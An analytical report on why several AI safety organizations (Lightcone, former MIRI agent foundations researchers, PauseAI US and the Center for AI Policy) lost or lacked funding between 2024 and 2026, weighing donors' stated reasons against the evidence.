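These comments confirm the most important part of Habryka's appeal, that Good Ventures had excluded the rationality community as a whole. Moskovitz had made that decision himself, without claiming that each project in the community was bad. The comments also make the strict rule about small amounts of community building plausible, because a donor who cannot tell in advance which grants he will regret gains little from examining them one at a time. But Moskovitz did not state that rule in the discussion. Habryka inferred it from an email he had received and from what he had heard from others.

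Moskovitz's comments don't show that Lightcone would have received a grant under a different policy. Many projects have positive expected value and still fall below a funding bar. He wrote only that he was willing to give up some value, and he was writing about a community, not one organization's budget.

Habryka thought the policy was wrong even on Moskovitz's own terms. Both men cared about the danger from AI, so Habryka wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on that danger, or to let Open Philanthropy do so. He argued that a funder could pay for a community's useful work without belonging to it. Moskovitz answered that he had no time to make such judgments himself, and he had already said he did not trust others to make them for him.

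They also disagreed about how far a donor must answer for what his money supports. Habryka argued that the public lets billionaires buy yachts without making them justify every purchase, so Moskovitz could fund good projects without defending each one. But in 2019 Moskovitz had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney. Although the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, many people in the city blamed him, and a public clarification helped only a little.

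He told that story to explain why he could not solve the problem by endowing an independent grantmaker. He had once proposed doing so, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants.

### How much reputation mattered

Habryka emphasized reputation most. In the 2024 appeal, he wrote that Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding anything with "unacceptable reputational costs for Dustin Moskovitz", but Moskovitz's own comments support a weaker claim.

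In the June discussion, Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had strong opinions about projects that might harm their public reputation or were "weird" in ways that might burden them otherwise. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, though he thought the burdens fell on the wider movement too. Readers took his reply as an admission that he was worried about publicity. He then withdrew it, explaining that he had agreed because the guess covered other burdens as well. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame", listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as other concerns, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him. Habryka answered that he had never meant publicity alone.

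In one comment that had little to do with publicity, Moskovitz said he did not want to wake up to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discover that he had paid for the platform. He said rationalists made room for such people through their habit of judging ideas separately from the people who hold them. Habryka defended the habit. He thought a discussion platform that worked properly would nearly always carry people its creators found despicable, and he said LessWrong did.

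A donor with no public profile can ignore Good Ventures' reason for leaving if it was mainly to protect a famous couple's reputation. But if Moskovitz objected to what the community's norms lead to, donors who share his objection have the same reason not to give, even privately. Moskovitz had both concerns, since he wrote that he could not escape responsibility for grantees "reputationally or otherwise". He never said how much each one mattered.

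In May 2025, Habryka gave a fuller account on a podcast co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand. He claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that this had tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka said a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation. A project that was safe, but not obviously so, might go unfunded because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

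If Habryka is right, Moskovitz's preferences blocked more projects than Moskovitz would have rejected himself. Alexander Berger had given some support for this when he wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some decisions his staff would recently have made on their own would now reflect the couple's views. In the June 2024 discussion, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect on the staff. But this is not independent confirmation, because he did not work in the office and was trusting Habryka's sense of how people there felt.

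The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead. One listener thought Habryka had presented a moral disagreement about racism as a worry about reputation, though the listener admitted knowing little about the background.

### What Open Philanthropy's staff thought of Lightcone

Habryka told donors in 2024 that none of Lightcone's past funders had come to think it less cost-effective. He added that, as far as he knew, most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety considered LessWrong very much worth funding and the rest of Lightcone's work at least promising.

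Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, commented under the appeal. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for his team's goals and would probably remain so for some years. He also thought that readers who shared Lightcone's aims could reasonably consider it one of their best options for giving.

Rose was more cautious than Habryka on two points. He wrote that Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and he was not sure what it would have decided. By his account, then, Good Ventures did not overrule a staff decision. He also had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects.

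He also doubted that an extra dollar would do as much good as the average dollar had. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so the site might be extremely valuable and still gain little from a larger budget. He guessed that Lightcone's returns fell off more steeply than those of many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, and called the figure "very made-up". He was more optimistic about extra money because Lightcone's staff had taken pay cuts and designed the site with care, but less optimistic because of some items on Habryka's wish list.

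### The appeal of December 2025

In *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) said Lightcone needed about $2 million to keep going in 2026 and hoped to raise $3 million. He expected it to close and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. If it raised between $1.4 million and $2 million, it would borrow against a neighboring property, which would cost roughly $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income.

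SFF offered to add 12.5 percent to donations of up to $2.6 million, for a maximum of $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a 25 percent match, but the FTX settlement debt halved it. Habryka expected that a fully successful campaign would nearly pay off the debt and let Lightcone receive future SFF recommendations in full.

Habryka's explanation of the gap had barely changed. He wrote that past funders had left because of political or institutional constraints, and that Coefficient Giving still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" covering Lightcone. This fits Berger's announcement two months earlier, which did not include rationality community building among the areas reopening. But "seemed" is weaker than the flat statement of 2024, and Habryka cited no new refusal. He also expected the EA Infrastructure Fund to stop giving because its new leaders, who had not yet turned him down, would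 worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

By June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal, about $57,000 above the level at which Habryka had expected to close. The total may be higher, because large donors could give cryptocurrency directly and the page may not count SFF's match. A match on the amount shown would add about $182,000.

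Moskovitz's money reached Lightcone again through SFF's 2026 round, even though Good Ventures had refused Open Philanthropy's recommendations. His grant was slightly more than the $3 million Habryka had hoped to raise from all donors in December. It was also about 17 times what Tallinn gave outright, though Tallinn had funded Lightcone throughout and his share may reflect the settlement debt.

It is unclear from the grant alone whether Moskovitz changed his mind about the community or decided to trust SFF's evaluators. Either would depart from his view in 2024 that giving through another grantmaker would not relieve him of responsibility. He had not ruled this out, saying he might return to the idea of an endowment if it became impossible to find enough other donors.

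### Other reasons not to fund Lightcone

Habryka's December appeal included endorsements and criticism, some of it from people who liked Lightcone but doubted that it needed more money. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 after the 2024 appeal, partly out of a sense of cooperation. But he thought further money would probably do more good elsewhere once Lightcone had the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid deep cuts. Another reader asked whether the six core staff should halve their pay, which averaged about $230,000. Lightcone's policy is to pay about 70 percent of what its staff could earn in industry.

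A donor who favored policy work explained the choice with made-up numbers. In the example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point on average, and Lightcone makes all of them 20 percent better, so Lightcone is worth two points. If well-chosen policy work is worth five, Lightcone is worth more than the average safety group but less than the best policy groups. The result depends almost entirely on the 20 percent figure, which nobody has measured. At 50 percent, Lightcone would also be worth five points.

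Critics also disagreed about which half of Lightcone was worth supporting. One wanted Lightcone to split up so that he could recommend Lighthaven without LessWrong. He argued that LessWrong's voting system encouraged groupthink and that the site drew writers away from independent blogs that would reach more people. Another thought LessWrong was immensely valuable but feared that paying for more features could make it worse. Because a single donation funds both halves, neither critic could easily choose between them.

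A donor who had given Lightcone $100,000 the year before decided not to give again in 2025. He was unenthusiastic about its newer public campaigns, which included the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The clients for that website had asked Habryka to print a disclaimer saying that hiring Lightcone did not mean they endorsed its other work. The donor thought it was fragile for Lightcone to put so much effort into helping people who did not want to be linked with it.

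Mikhail Samin opposed any donations to Lightcone. He argued that LessWrong costs far less to run than Lightcone spends, and that donors might not approve of how it uses the rest. He objected in particular that Lighthaven operated like a business that would rent to groups working against Lightcone's stated aims, including for events on making AI more capable. He said he knew people who regretted donating. He also accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals, a charge that outsiders cannot easily check.

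None of these critics needed Good Ventures' reasons to reach their conclusions. Most of their objections concern what another dollar would do, and excluding a whole category from funding does not test that.

### CFAR and SPARC

Todd's list includes the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and SPARC as well as Lightcone. Open Philanthropy's own estimates, which Habryka reproduced in the 2024 appeal, suggest caution in assuming that all three lost Good Ventures' money for the same reason.

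In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people doing work it thought promising and asked what had helped them get there. It weighted each answer by how much impact it expected the person's work to have, then compared each program's weighted total with the program's cost. SPARC cost $9 per point of impact, LessWrong $46 and CFAR $273. CFAR's cost per point was the highest of the five programs in the published table and about 30 times SPARC's.

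The figures are rough. SPARC relies mostly on volunteers, and the estimate treated their time as free. Rose also warned that surveying the people a program had helped would miss most of the harm it did. Even so, Good Ventures stopped funding both the cheapest and the most expensive program in the table, as one would expect if it was excluding a community without ranking its projects.

Open Philanthropy's staff could also have had their own doubts about CFAR's cost. SPARC looks much less likely to have fallen below the funding bar, but two exclusions may have applied to it, because it teaches teenagers and Todd lists high school outreach as a separate area that Good Ventures had left. If Good Ventures ended only its exclusion of the rationality community, Lightcone could become eligible again, but SPARC might not.

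## Agent foundations research

Agent foundations is the theory of goal-directed agents. Researchers in the field want to predict how an AI system far smarter than people would behave after it had learned a great deal, rewritten itself and interacted with other agents.

One central problem in agent foundations research is self-trust. Suppose an AI system can build a smarter successor that must stay safe. The first system cannot predict the successor's decisions in detail, so it needs general grounds for trusting it. One idea is that each system should act only when it can prove the action is safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the first system must know that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem shows that a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The first system therefore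 cannot give blanket approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one that used a weaker formal system, but the next successor would have to be weaker again. Abram Demski, who worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls his research program "tiling agents". It concerns when a self-modifying agent will preserve its safety properties, or more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another.

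Going by Todd's list, a MIRI theorist might lack funding because Open Philanthropy thought little of most agent foundations research, or because Good Ventures had stopped funding the rationality community. MIRI had already closed its agent foundations team when Todd wrote in December 2024.

### Why MIRI closed its team

MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and it made public communication and policy change its top priority. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding. In the discussion of the June newsletter, a MIRI staff member explained that the leaders did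 not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but said it was still good that the research existed.

MIRI published the news on 14 June 2024, the day Good Ventures announced its exits. The shared date is probably a coincidence, since Demski wrote that the decision process had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI was also still funded by large gifts from 2020 and 2021. Its leaders had no reason to hold ties to rationalists against their own staff, so their decision shows that someone could decline to fund this research purely because of doubts about the research.

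### Few appeals name a refusal

The appeals below contain little evidence that large funders rejected agent foundations as such. The clearest account of a refusal concerns AI Safety Camp, which also covers many other subjects.

| Appeal | Funder that declined | Reason | Evidence for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski, August 2024 | None named | None given | None |
| AFFINE, for former MIRI researchers | SFF, in part | None given | None |
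| AI Safety Camp, January 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | Weak research leads and directions | Grantmaker's own statement |
| AI Safety Camp, January 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Unknown, though not its leaders' protests | Grantmaker's own statement |
| MIRI, December 2025 | None named | None given | None |

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had applied for grants but not yet secured any. Some applications may still have been pending. He asked readers to support him through Patreon, a site for monthly donations, and said he would much rather be paid by people who valued his work than regularly justify it in grant applications. So he had a reason to ask the public for money even if no funder had refused him.

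AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. One of the people involved wrote that it received only "relatively small amounts". Longterm Wiki, a reference site that copies grant records, lists $79,000 from SFF to AFFINE in 2025, though that person may have meant other grants. A reader of Demski's appeal put a full alignment researcher's salary at $10,000 a month, so $79,000 would pay one person for about eight months.

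SFF is a useful comparison because its evaluators, many of them friends of Lightcone's staff, were not avoiding rationalists. But a small SFF grant does not prove they rated the research poorly, because competition for SFF's money was unusually strong. Todd estimated that the groups on his list faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the 2024 round.

AI Safety Camp is an online program where newcomers work on research projects. Its 26 projects in early 2024 ranged from agent foundations to copyright litigation. AI Safety Camp (2024) warned that this camp might be the last and asked for donations to reach a $28,000 threshold.

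A grantmaker who had assessed an earlier camp for the Long-Term Future Fund explained why the fund had declined the camp. He found almost none of the research directions or project leaders exciting and thought the leaders were markedly weaker than in past years, though he still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps. Open Philanthropy had also declined the camp. When a forum writer guessed that the organizers' public stances made them politically untouchable, the head of the responsible team replied that the organizers' involvement in protests against AI had played no part, but did not give the actual reason.

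AI Safety Camp survived. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists $90,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025, plus a matching pledge of $110,000. Ellen's later appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, set a goal of $300,000, but the camp needed only $40,000 to run 25 projects. It raised $45,115.

Two other groups received institutional money. SFF gave $55,000 to Orthogonal, an agent foundations group, in July 2023. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, runs a fellowship that compares intelligent behavior in natural and artificial systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes its support for one track of that fellowship, on risks from interactions among many AI systems. The foundation was paying for the part of the program closest to its mission, so its support is weak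 evidence about whether institutional funders would pay for the rest.

### MIRI's appeal of December 2025

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years had almost nothing to do with agent foundations. In December, MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million to support its communications and governance teams. The appeal mentioned only "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research.

MIRI's $6 million funding gap came from its policy of holding two years' expenses in reserve. It expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, which made its reserve target $16 million. Without any donations, it would still have had enough money for about 15 months. MIRI did not name any funder that had refused it, though it said it did not know how many of its past funders would support its new work.

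According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF matched $1.6 million of it. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. In 2024 Moskovitz had wanted to stop funding the rationality community, so his gift shows that by 2026 belonging to that community no longer disqualified a group from his support. The gift is weak evidence of his view of agent foundations, because MIRI had closed its agent foundations team 18 months earlier.

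### Theory that large funders did support

By August 2026 Coefficient Giving had granted $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. The grant is more than four times the size of SFF's entire 2025 round.

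Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. In its launch post, Resolution listed agent foundations as one of many areas it found exciting.

It then hired Demski and Garrabrant, along with Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue the research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. Coefficient Giving is therefore presumably now funding some of the people MIRI let go in 2024.

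This rules out the claim that in 2026 Coefficient Giving refuses to fund any theory, or anyone who once worked on it at MIRI. It is weaker evidence that Coefficient Giving now thinks agent foundations meets its funding bar, because Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and a team of five would be 6 to 13 percent of them. It is also unclear whether Coefficient Giving knew about the team when it approved the grant, or whether the money came from Good Ventures.

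Researchers in universities and elsewhere had another source of funding in UK AISI's Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, an average of £450,000 per funded project. UK AISI offered grants of up to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project*. Contributors included OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million and wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support "conceptual approaches" outside the large AI companies. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year.

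The £27 million was for alignment research of every kind, so it is only an upper limit on what theorists received. UK AISI is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. The Alignment Research Center is a closer comparison. Open Philanthropy funded it in 2022, and Resolution counts it among the field's excellent theory institutions. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund some theory even in the years when it judged most agent foundations work to be below its bar.

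### Four explanations

The best-supported explanation is that funders doubted the research could produce useful results in time. MIRI's leaders had the same doubt, and Gillen thinks his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. According to Longterm Wiki's *Request for Proposals*, an Open Philanthropy call for technical research favored work grounded in experiments on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. This summary is secondhand, but it fits Todd's account.

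Doubts about timing could also explain why the money came in 2026. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make nontrivial progress on theory. If they cut a 20-year research program to five years, a funder that expected superintelligence in ten might decide to support it, even if its opinion of the original program hadn't improved.

A shortage of grantmakers able to judge the work probably made things worse. Todd reported that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire for technical safety, and a new definition or theorem about ideal agents is hard to test against present-day AI. Yet Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant to Resolution only six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at UK AISI and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so a grantmaker could rely partly on his record, while a theorist applying alone is harder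 to assess.

Large funders may also have received few applications. Until mid-2024, MIRI paid the best-known researchers in the field. After leaving, they had no shared organization, and a supporter trying to set one up wrote that they had not settled on a leadership structure or an agenda. Neither Demski nor the AFFINE organizer mentioned applying to Open Philanthropy. Resolution, which had argued that having one large organization would make raising money easier, gave funders one to support.

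MIRI's association with rationalists was an obstacle to raising money, because Good Ventures' exclusion applied regardless of what MIRI's staff were studying. In June 2024, one reader predicted that the theorists might find it easier to raise money after leaving MIRI, since some funders disagreed with its politics. Their move to Resolution fits this prediction, but it also fits the explanation about timing. Association cannot be the only explanation, since MIRI's own leaders declined to keep paying for the research.

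### Is the research worth funding?

The researchers' strongest argument is that experiments on today's AI systems may not show how a superintelligent one will behave. Gillen points out that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, but AI researchers cannot, and he wants a theory that would let them. AFFINE's organizers argue in their retrospective that funders and training programs reward quick, easily explained results, which pushes newcomers toward easier but less important problems. If they are right, agent foundations would be short of money even if it were valuable.

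The research may also be useful as insurance. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave the program $25,000 wrote that some of the basic research it supports is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if AI systems cannot be trusted to help solve alignment, or if there is more time than the donor expects. Another supporter argued in 2024 that the field should have this kind of work ready in case AI systems became able to speed it up, an idea that is now part of Resolution's plan.

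Funders can reply that years of work have produced ideas but had little effect on real systems. A MIRI employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 appeal, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Resolution, which has an interest in promoting theory, wrote that none of the existing theory nonprofits had yet affected how deep learning works in the most advanced systems.

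MIRI also kept much of its research private for years, which made it harder for outsiders to judge. Demski came to think the secrecy had slowed the work by cutting researchers off from feedback.

Gillen ranks his own field below efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence, so a donor who agrees with him would usually give to those efforts first.

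## Grassroots campaigning and direct lobbying

Much of the effort to slow or regulate the race to superintelligence consists of protests, public campaigns and lobbying. Two American groups doing this work ran short of money within about six months of each other. PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI, appealed to the public for donations in late 2024 and survived. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety audits, appealed in May 2025 and closed about a month later.

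### PauseAI US in late 2024

PauseAI US wrote on Manifund that it had received less money than it expected and could operate only until the end of 2024. It asked for $150,000 to continue until mid-2025. The group had three full-time employees and spent just under $300,000 a year, mostly on salaries. It planned quarterly protests, monthly leafleting, and lobbying by its staff and by volunteers, who would write to their representatives.

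The group said it could do good even if it never won its treaty, because openly demanding a pause would make more moderate safety measures easier to pass. It also thought protests showed the public how serious the danger was, since people might reasonably doubt that AI companies were doing something so dangerous if nobody was protesting.

PauseAI US said it had received several speculation grants from SFF and was surprised to get nothing in the main round. A speculation grant needs only one enthusiast, so the group could have had keen supporters at SFF and still have ranked too low, which would make this a below-bar refusal. A categorical exclusion is unlikely, because SFF had already given the group money and the group's founder, Holly Elmore, later counted SFF among its funders.

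In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore also told forum users that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". This helps explain why PauseAI US had no very large funder, but not why it was suddenly short of money, since Open Philanthropy had never supported it. The 2024 shortfall is therefore mostly evidence about a decision by SFF rather than about Open Philanthropy.

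Her phrase could mean that Open Philanthropy disliked the demand for a pause, feared a partisan backlash, or did not want its name linked to protests. Elmore later wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win the AI race. The motive is her guess, and the word "runaround" suggests she may never have got a clear answer.

The appeal raised $100,000, about a third of a year's budget. Greg Colbourn gave $90,000 of this in a single donation of one bitcoin, according to the ledger on Manifund's *PauseAI US*. He wrote that he was disappointed to see all the big AI safety funders still focusing on technical work, which he did not expect to succeed in time.

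PauseAI US then obtained its own charitable status and moved its fundraising elsewhere. In a later appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore put the group's annual budget at $440,000. The group was still active in April 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that it was among the campaign groups facing questions that month after an attempt to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

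A month later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants, announced a $200,000 grant to the group. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) says the grant is for raising public awareness and building community engagement around the message that nobody should build powerful AI until we know how to keep it safe. FLI may have decided on the grant before the attack, but it was willing to announce it afterwards.

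### The Center for AI Policy in spring 2025

CAIP was much more expensive to run. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote that it needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten and had about $150,000 left. At $133,000 a month, that would last until the end of May.

He wanted Congress to require private safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and to create a small government office that could block a system's release if its audit was inadequate. He did not ask for a pause. In his experience, congressional staff responded to the idea of a pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, whereas CAIP was invited back when it proposed mandatory audits. CAIP's closure is therefore poor evidence that funders refuse to support a pause.

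Green-Lowe named eight funders he had approached without success: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. He said none of them could share a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They told him that other opportunities looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard from others that CAIP was not a good use of money.

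Only one of those reasons is an objection to advocacy in general, and Green-Lowe did not say who gave it. The other two are consistent with a funder rejecting a proposal because it fell below the funding bar, though a funder could also give either one to avoid a harder conversation.

CAIP's earlier fundraising success also makes it less likely that donors object to lobbying in general. In 2024, several donors gave it six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding and recruiting an employee took him about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour. He hired accordingly, but CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025. Its aims had not changed much, so donors had changed their minds about either politics or CAIP.

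The list of refusals omits SFF and FLI, two of the funders most likely to support CAIP, because CAIP's applications to them were still pending when Green-Lowe wrote. SFF had funded CAIP before. Green-Lowe expected FLI's answer in June and any money from SFF in September or October. Operating until then would have cost CAIP another $400,000 to $530,000, and SFF might still have said no.

SFF had also announced that it would put limits on grants to 501(c)(4) nonprofits such as CAIP. These American organizations can lobby freely, but their donors get no tax deduction. Donations to a 501(c)(3) charity are deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying. Many foundations give only to charities. CAIP was setting up a partner charity, but the tax authorities had not yet approved it, and a private donor's pledge depended on their decision.

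Green-Lowe considered shrinking CAIP but decided it would not work. CAIP had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and he thought they needed policy experts, organizers and a communications director to support them. Congressional offices had asked whom CAIP represented and which other groups backed its proposals, and CAIP had lost credibility when nobody on staff was responsible for finding out. This is a reasonable argument for a team of ten, but the decision not to shrink left CAIP with no cheaper way to wait for the pending decisions.

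Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in early June that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

### What donors wanted to know

In the discussion of his appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that he was still confused about why donors had declined, despite several conversations and emails with them. At least one major donor had said it was trying to measure counterfactual impact, meaning the difference CAIP's work made compared with what would have happened anyway. The donor estimated how much good CAIP's proposed laws would do if they passed, then asked how close they had come to passing.

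Green-Lowe replied that this should favor CAIP, because its proposed laws were less likely to pass than those of most other groups but would do much more good. If a strict law is a tenth as likely to pass as a moderate one but does 20 times as much good, its expected value is twice as high.

But neither the donor's question nor Green-Lowe's reply quite measures counterfactual impact. If a law would do *V* units of good and CAIP raises its chance of passing by *d*, CAIP contributes *dV*. How close the law came to passing depends on its total chance, which may have little to do with CAIP. A popular bill can be almost certain to pass whether or not a particular group lobbies for it. For example, Green-Lowe said in his appeal that Congress would probably pass moderate bills once it had time, and that CAIP could do little to hurry it. Similarly, a strict law may have no chance no matter what CAIP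 does.

The donor's test especially disadvantaged CAIP because CAIP was preparing for a crisis. Green-Lowe thought Congress might act only after an AI disaster or another dramatic event, and he wanted it to have a well-understood plan ready by then. He believed Congress had missed such a chance in the spring of 2023, when legislators were alarmed about AI but the AI safety movement had no concrete bill to offer. If the chance of a suitable crisis is *q*, CAIP's contribution is *qdV*, where *d* is now the difference its preparation would make in that crisis. A donor looking at how close the bill was to passing in 2025 would miss almost all of that contribution.

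Nobody can observe *d* before the crisis, so a donor must judge CAIP on less direct evidence. Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices and 46 appearances in the mainstream media. He said three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, none of which became law, but he could not name the offices without breaking Washington's rules of discretion. Other claims were easier to check, such as the claim that three offices had quoted CAIP's endorsements in press releases.

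A donor who had looked into CAIP commented that its accomplishments were hard to verify. He found that only two of its listed staff had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, and he thought it would be strange if a new account could raise $1.6 million there by announcing that CAIP was about to close. He also asked what its communications team did.

Green-Lowe answered that he had met this donor in 2023 and sent him a 15-page document the next spring, with a numerical estimate of how much CAIP had reduced the risk of catastrophe. CAIP also sent out an annual report and held events where anyone could see which congressional staff came. He said he would gladly have taken donors to a meeting if they had asked. He conceded that CAIP should perhaps have posted on the forums earlier, and said it had turned to the public only as a last resort.

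The donor then softened his criticism, saying that he did not know enough about policy to criticize CAIP's work and that his larger complaint was with funders who kept their reasoning private. He thought CAIP would have wasted less time if someone had told it plainly that its work did not meet funders' standards. Green-Lowe agreed, adding that donors had eventually said other groups were more cost-effective but could not or would not explain how they measured this.

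### Was it CAIP or its cause?

Thomas Larsen, a co-founder with many connections in AI safety, left CAIP in the spring of 2024, less than a year after it started. One commenter in the same discussion guessed that donors had trusted Larsen and lost interest when he left. Green-Lowe first called the departure a possible factor, but later agreed with another commenter that it was the most important part of the story and that funders had given it far too much weight.

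According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and wanted to do research and writing. A donor could reasonably treat the first two reasons as evidence about CAIP's prospects. But many donors may have heard the same news and repeated it to each other, in which case eight refusals would be much weaker evidence than eight independent judgments. One reason Green-Lowe reported, that a funder had heard unfavorable things from third parties, is consistent with this.

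A former CAIP employee who investigated the closure first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but came to think this was too strong. Several people familiar with AI safety funding told him that the main problem was CAIP itself, which had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs. Its staff had also disagreed about direction, and two founding members had left early. These criticisms deserve some weight because he had worked there and wanted more money to go to advocacy. He still thought funders set too high a bar for it.

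Commenters under the appeal suggested two other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, pointed to press coverage that linked AI safety advocates to their rich funders, which could have made well-known donors nervous. Another noted that many large funders have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do, which could bias them against groups that might slow those companies down. That commenter was not confident that this had affected CAIP and mentioned an important exception, Jaan Tallinn, who had funded CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

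### How much money goes to advocacy

Green-Lowe's appeal opened a series of posts arguing that donors should move money from AI governance research to advocacy. In his summary of the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio was backwards. He thought the main problem was that AI companies had strong financial incentives to take risks. In his view, researchers already understood that problem fairly well, and changing those incentives would take political effort.

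He also argued that much governance research was too abstract to help a legislator, and that good ideas would not spread through Congress unless someone turned them into bills and explained them to staff who had very little time for AI. In a later post, he criticized funders for having no formal criteria for choosing grants.

His count covered only people working on governance research or advocacy. It left out technical safety researchers, students, and people who mainly recruit, raise money or organize conferences. The former CAIP employee thought the true ratio was closer to five to one. He also roughly estimated that direct advocacy made up about 2.5 percent of AI safety spending, or $20 million of roughly $800 million a year. He was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent.

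That range is wide partly because funders leave some political grants out of their public records. Even a precise figure would not show that funders had refused advocates, since a field can have few advocates because few people with political experience have applied for the jobs. As recently as 2024, Green-Lowe found hiring harder than fundraising. The former employee also reported that some people saw skilled, trusted advocates as scarcer than money, and that Open Philanthropy seemed open to funding an organization that would train more of them.

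The ratio is also little help in deciding on the next grant, because three researchers to one advocate could be too many researchers or too few, depending on what each would do with another dollar. Advocacy can do lasting harm, for example by turning AI safety into a partisan issue or by getting Congress to pass a bad law that it never repeals. Funders who fear this may want unusually strong evidence that an advocacy group's leaders have good judgment, and CAIP's turnover would have worried them.

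### Advocacy that large funders paid for

The AI Policy Institute tries to influence many of the same politicians as CAIP did. It polls Americans about AI, briefs members of Congress and talks to the press, emphasizing the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. It reports receiving about $2.3 million from SFF in 12 months, but the two grants it itemizes, a $200,000 speculation grant and $1.435 million from the main round, total only $1.635 million. Even the lower figure is slightly more than CAIP's minimum annual budget.

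The institute is a 501(c)(3) charity, so SFF's limit on 501(c)(4) groups would not have applied to it. Its president, Mark Beall, is a former Pentagon official who has also led lobbying at the AI Policy Network, a separate group. Separating education from lobbying makes it easier for a foundation to fund part of the work. CAIP was still waiting for approval of its own charity when it ran out of money.

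Even with SFF's support, the institute asked the public for more money because it had $1.8 million in hand and a 2026 budget of $3.87 million, more than triple the $1.12 million it spent in 2025. It says that more than 30 members of Congress have seriously discussed risks from highly advanced AI and claims substantial credit for that, but it gives no way to separate its influence from the effect of AI's rapid progress.

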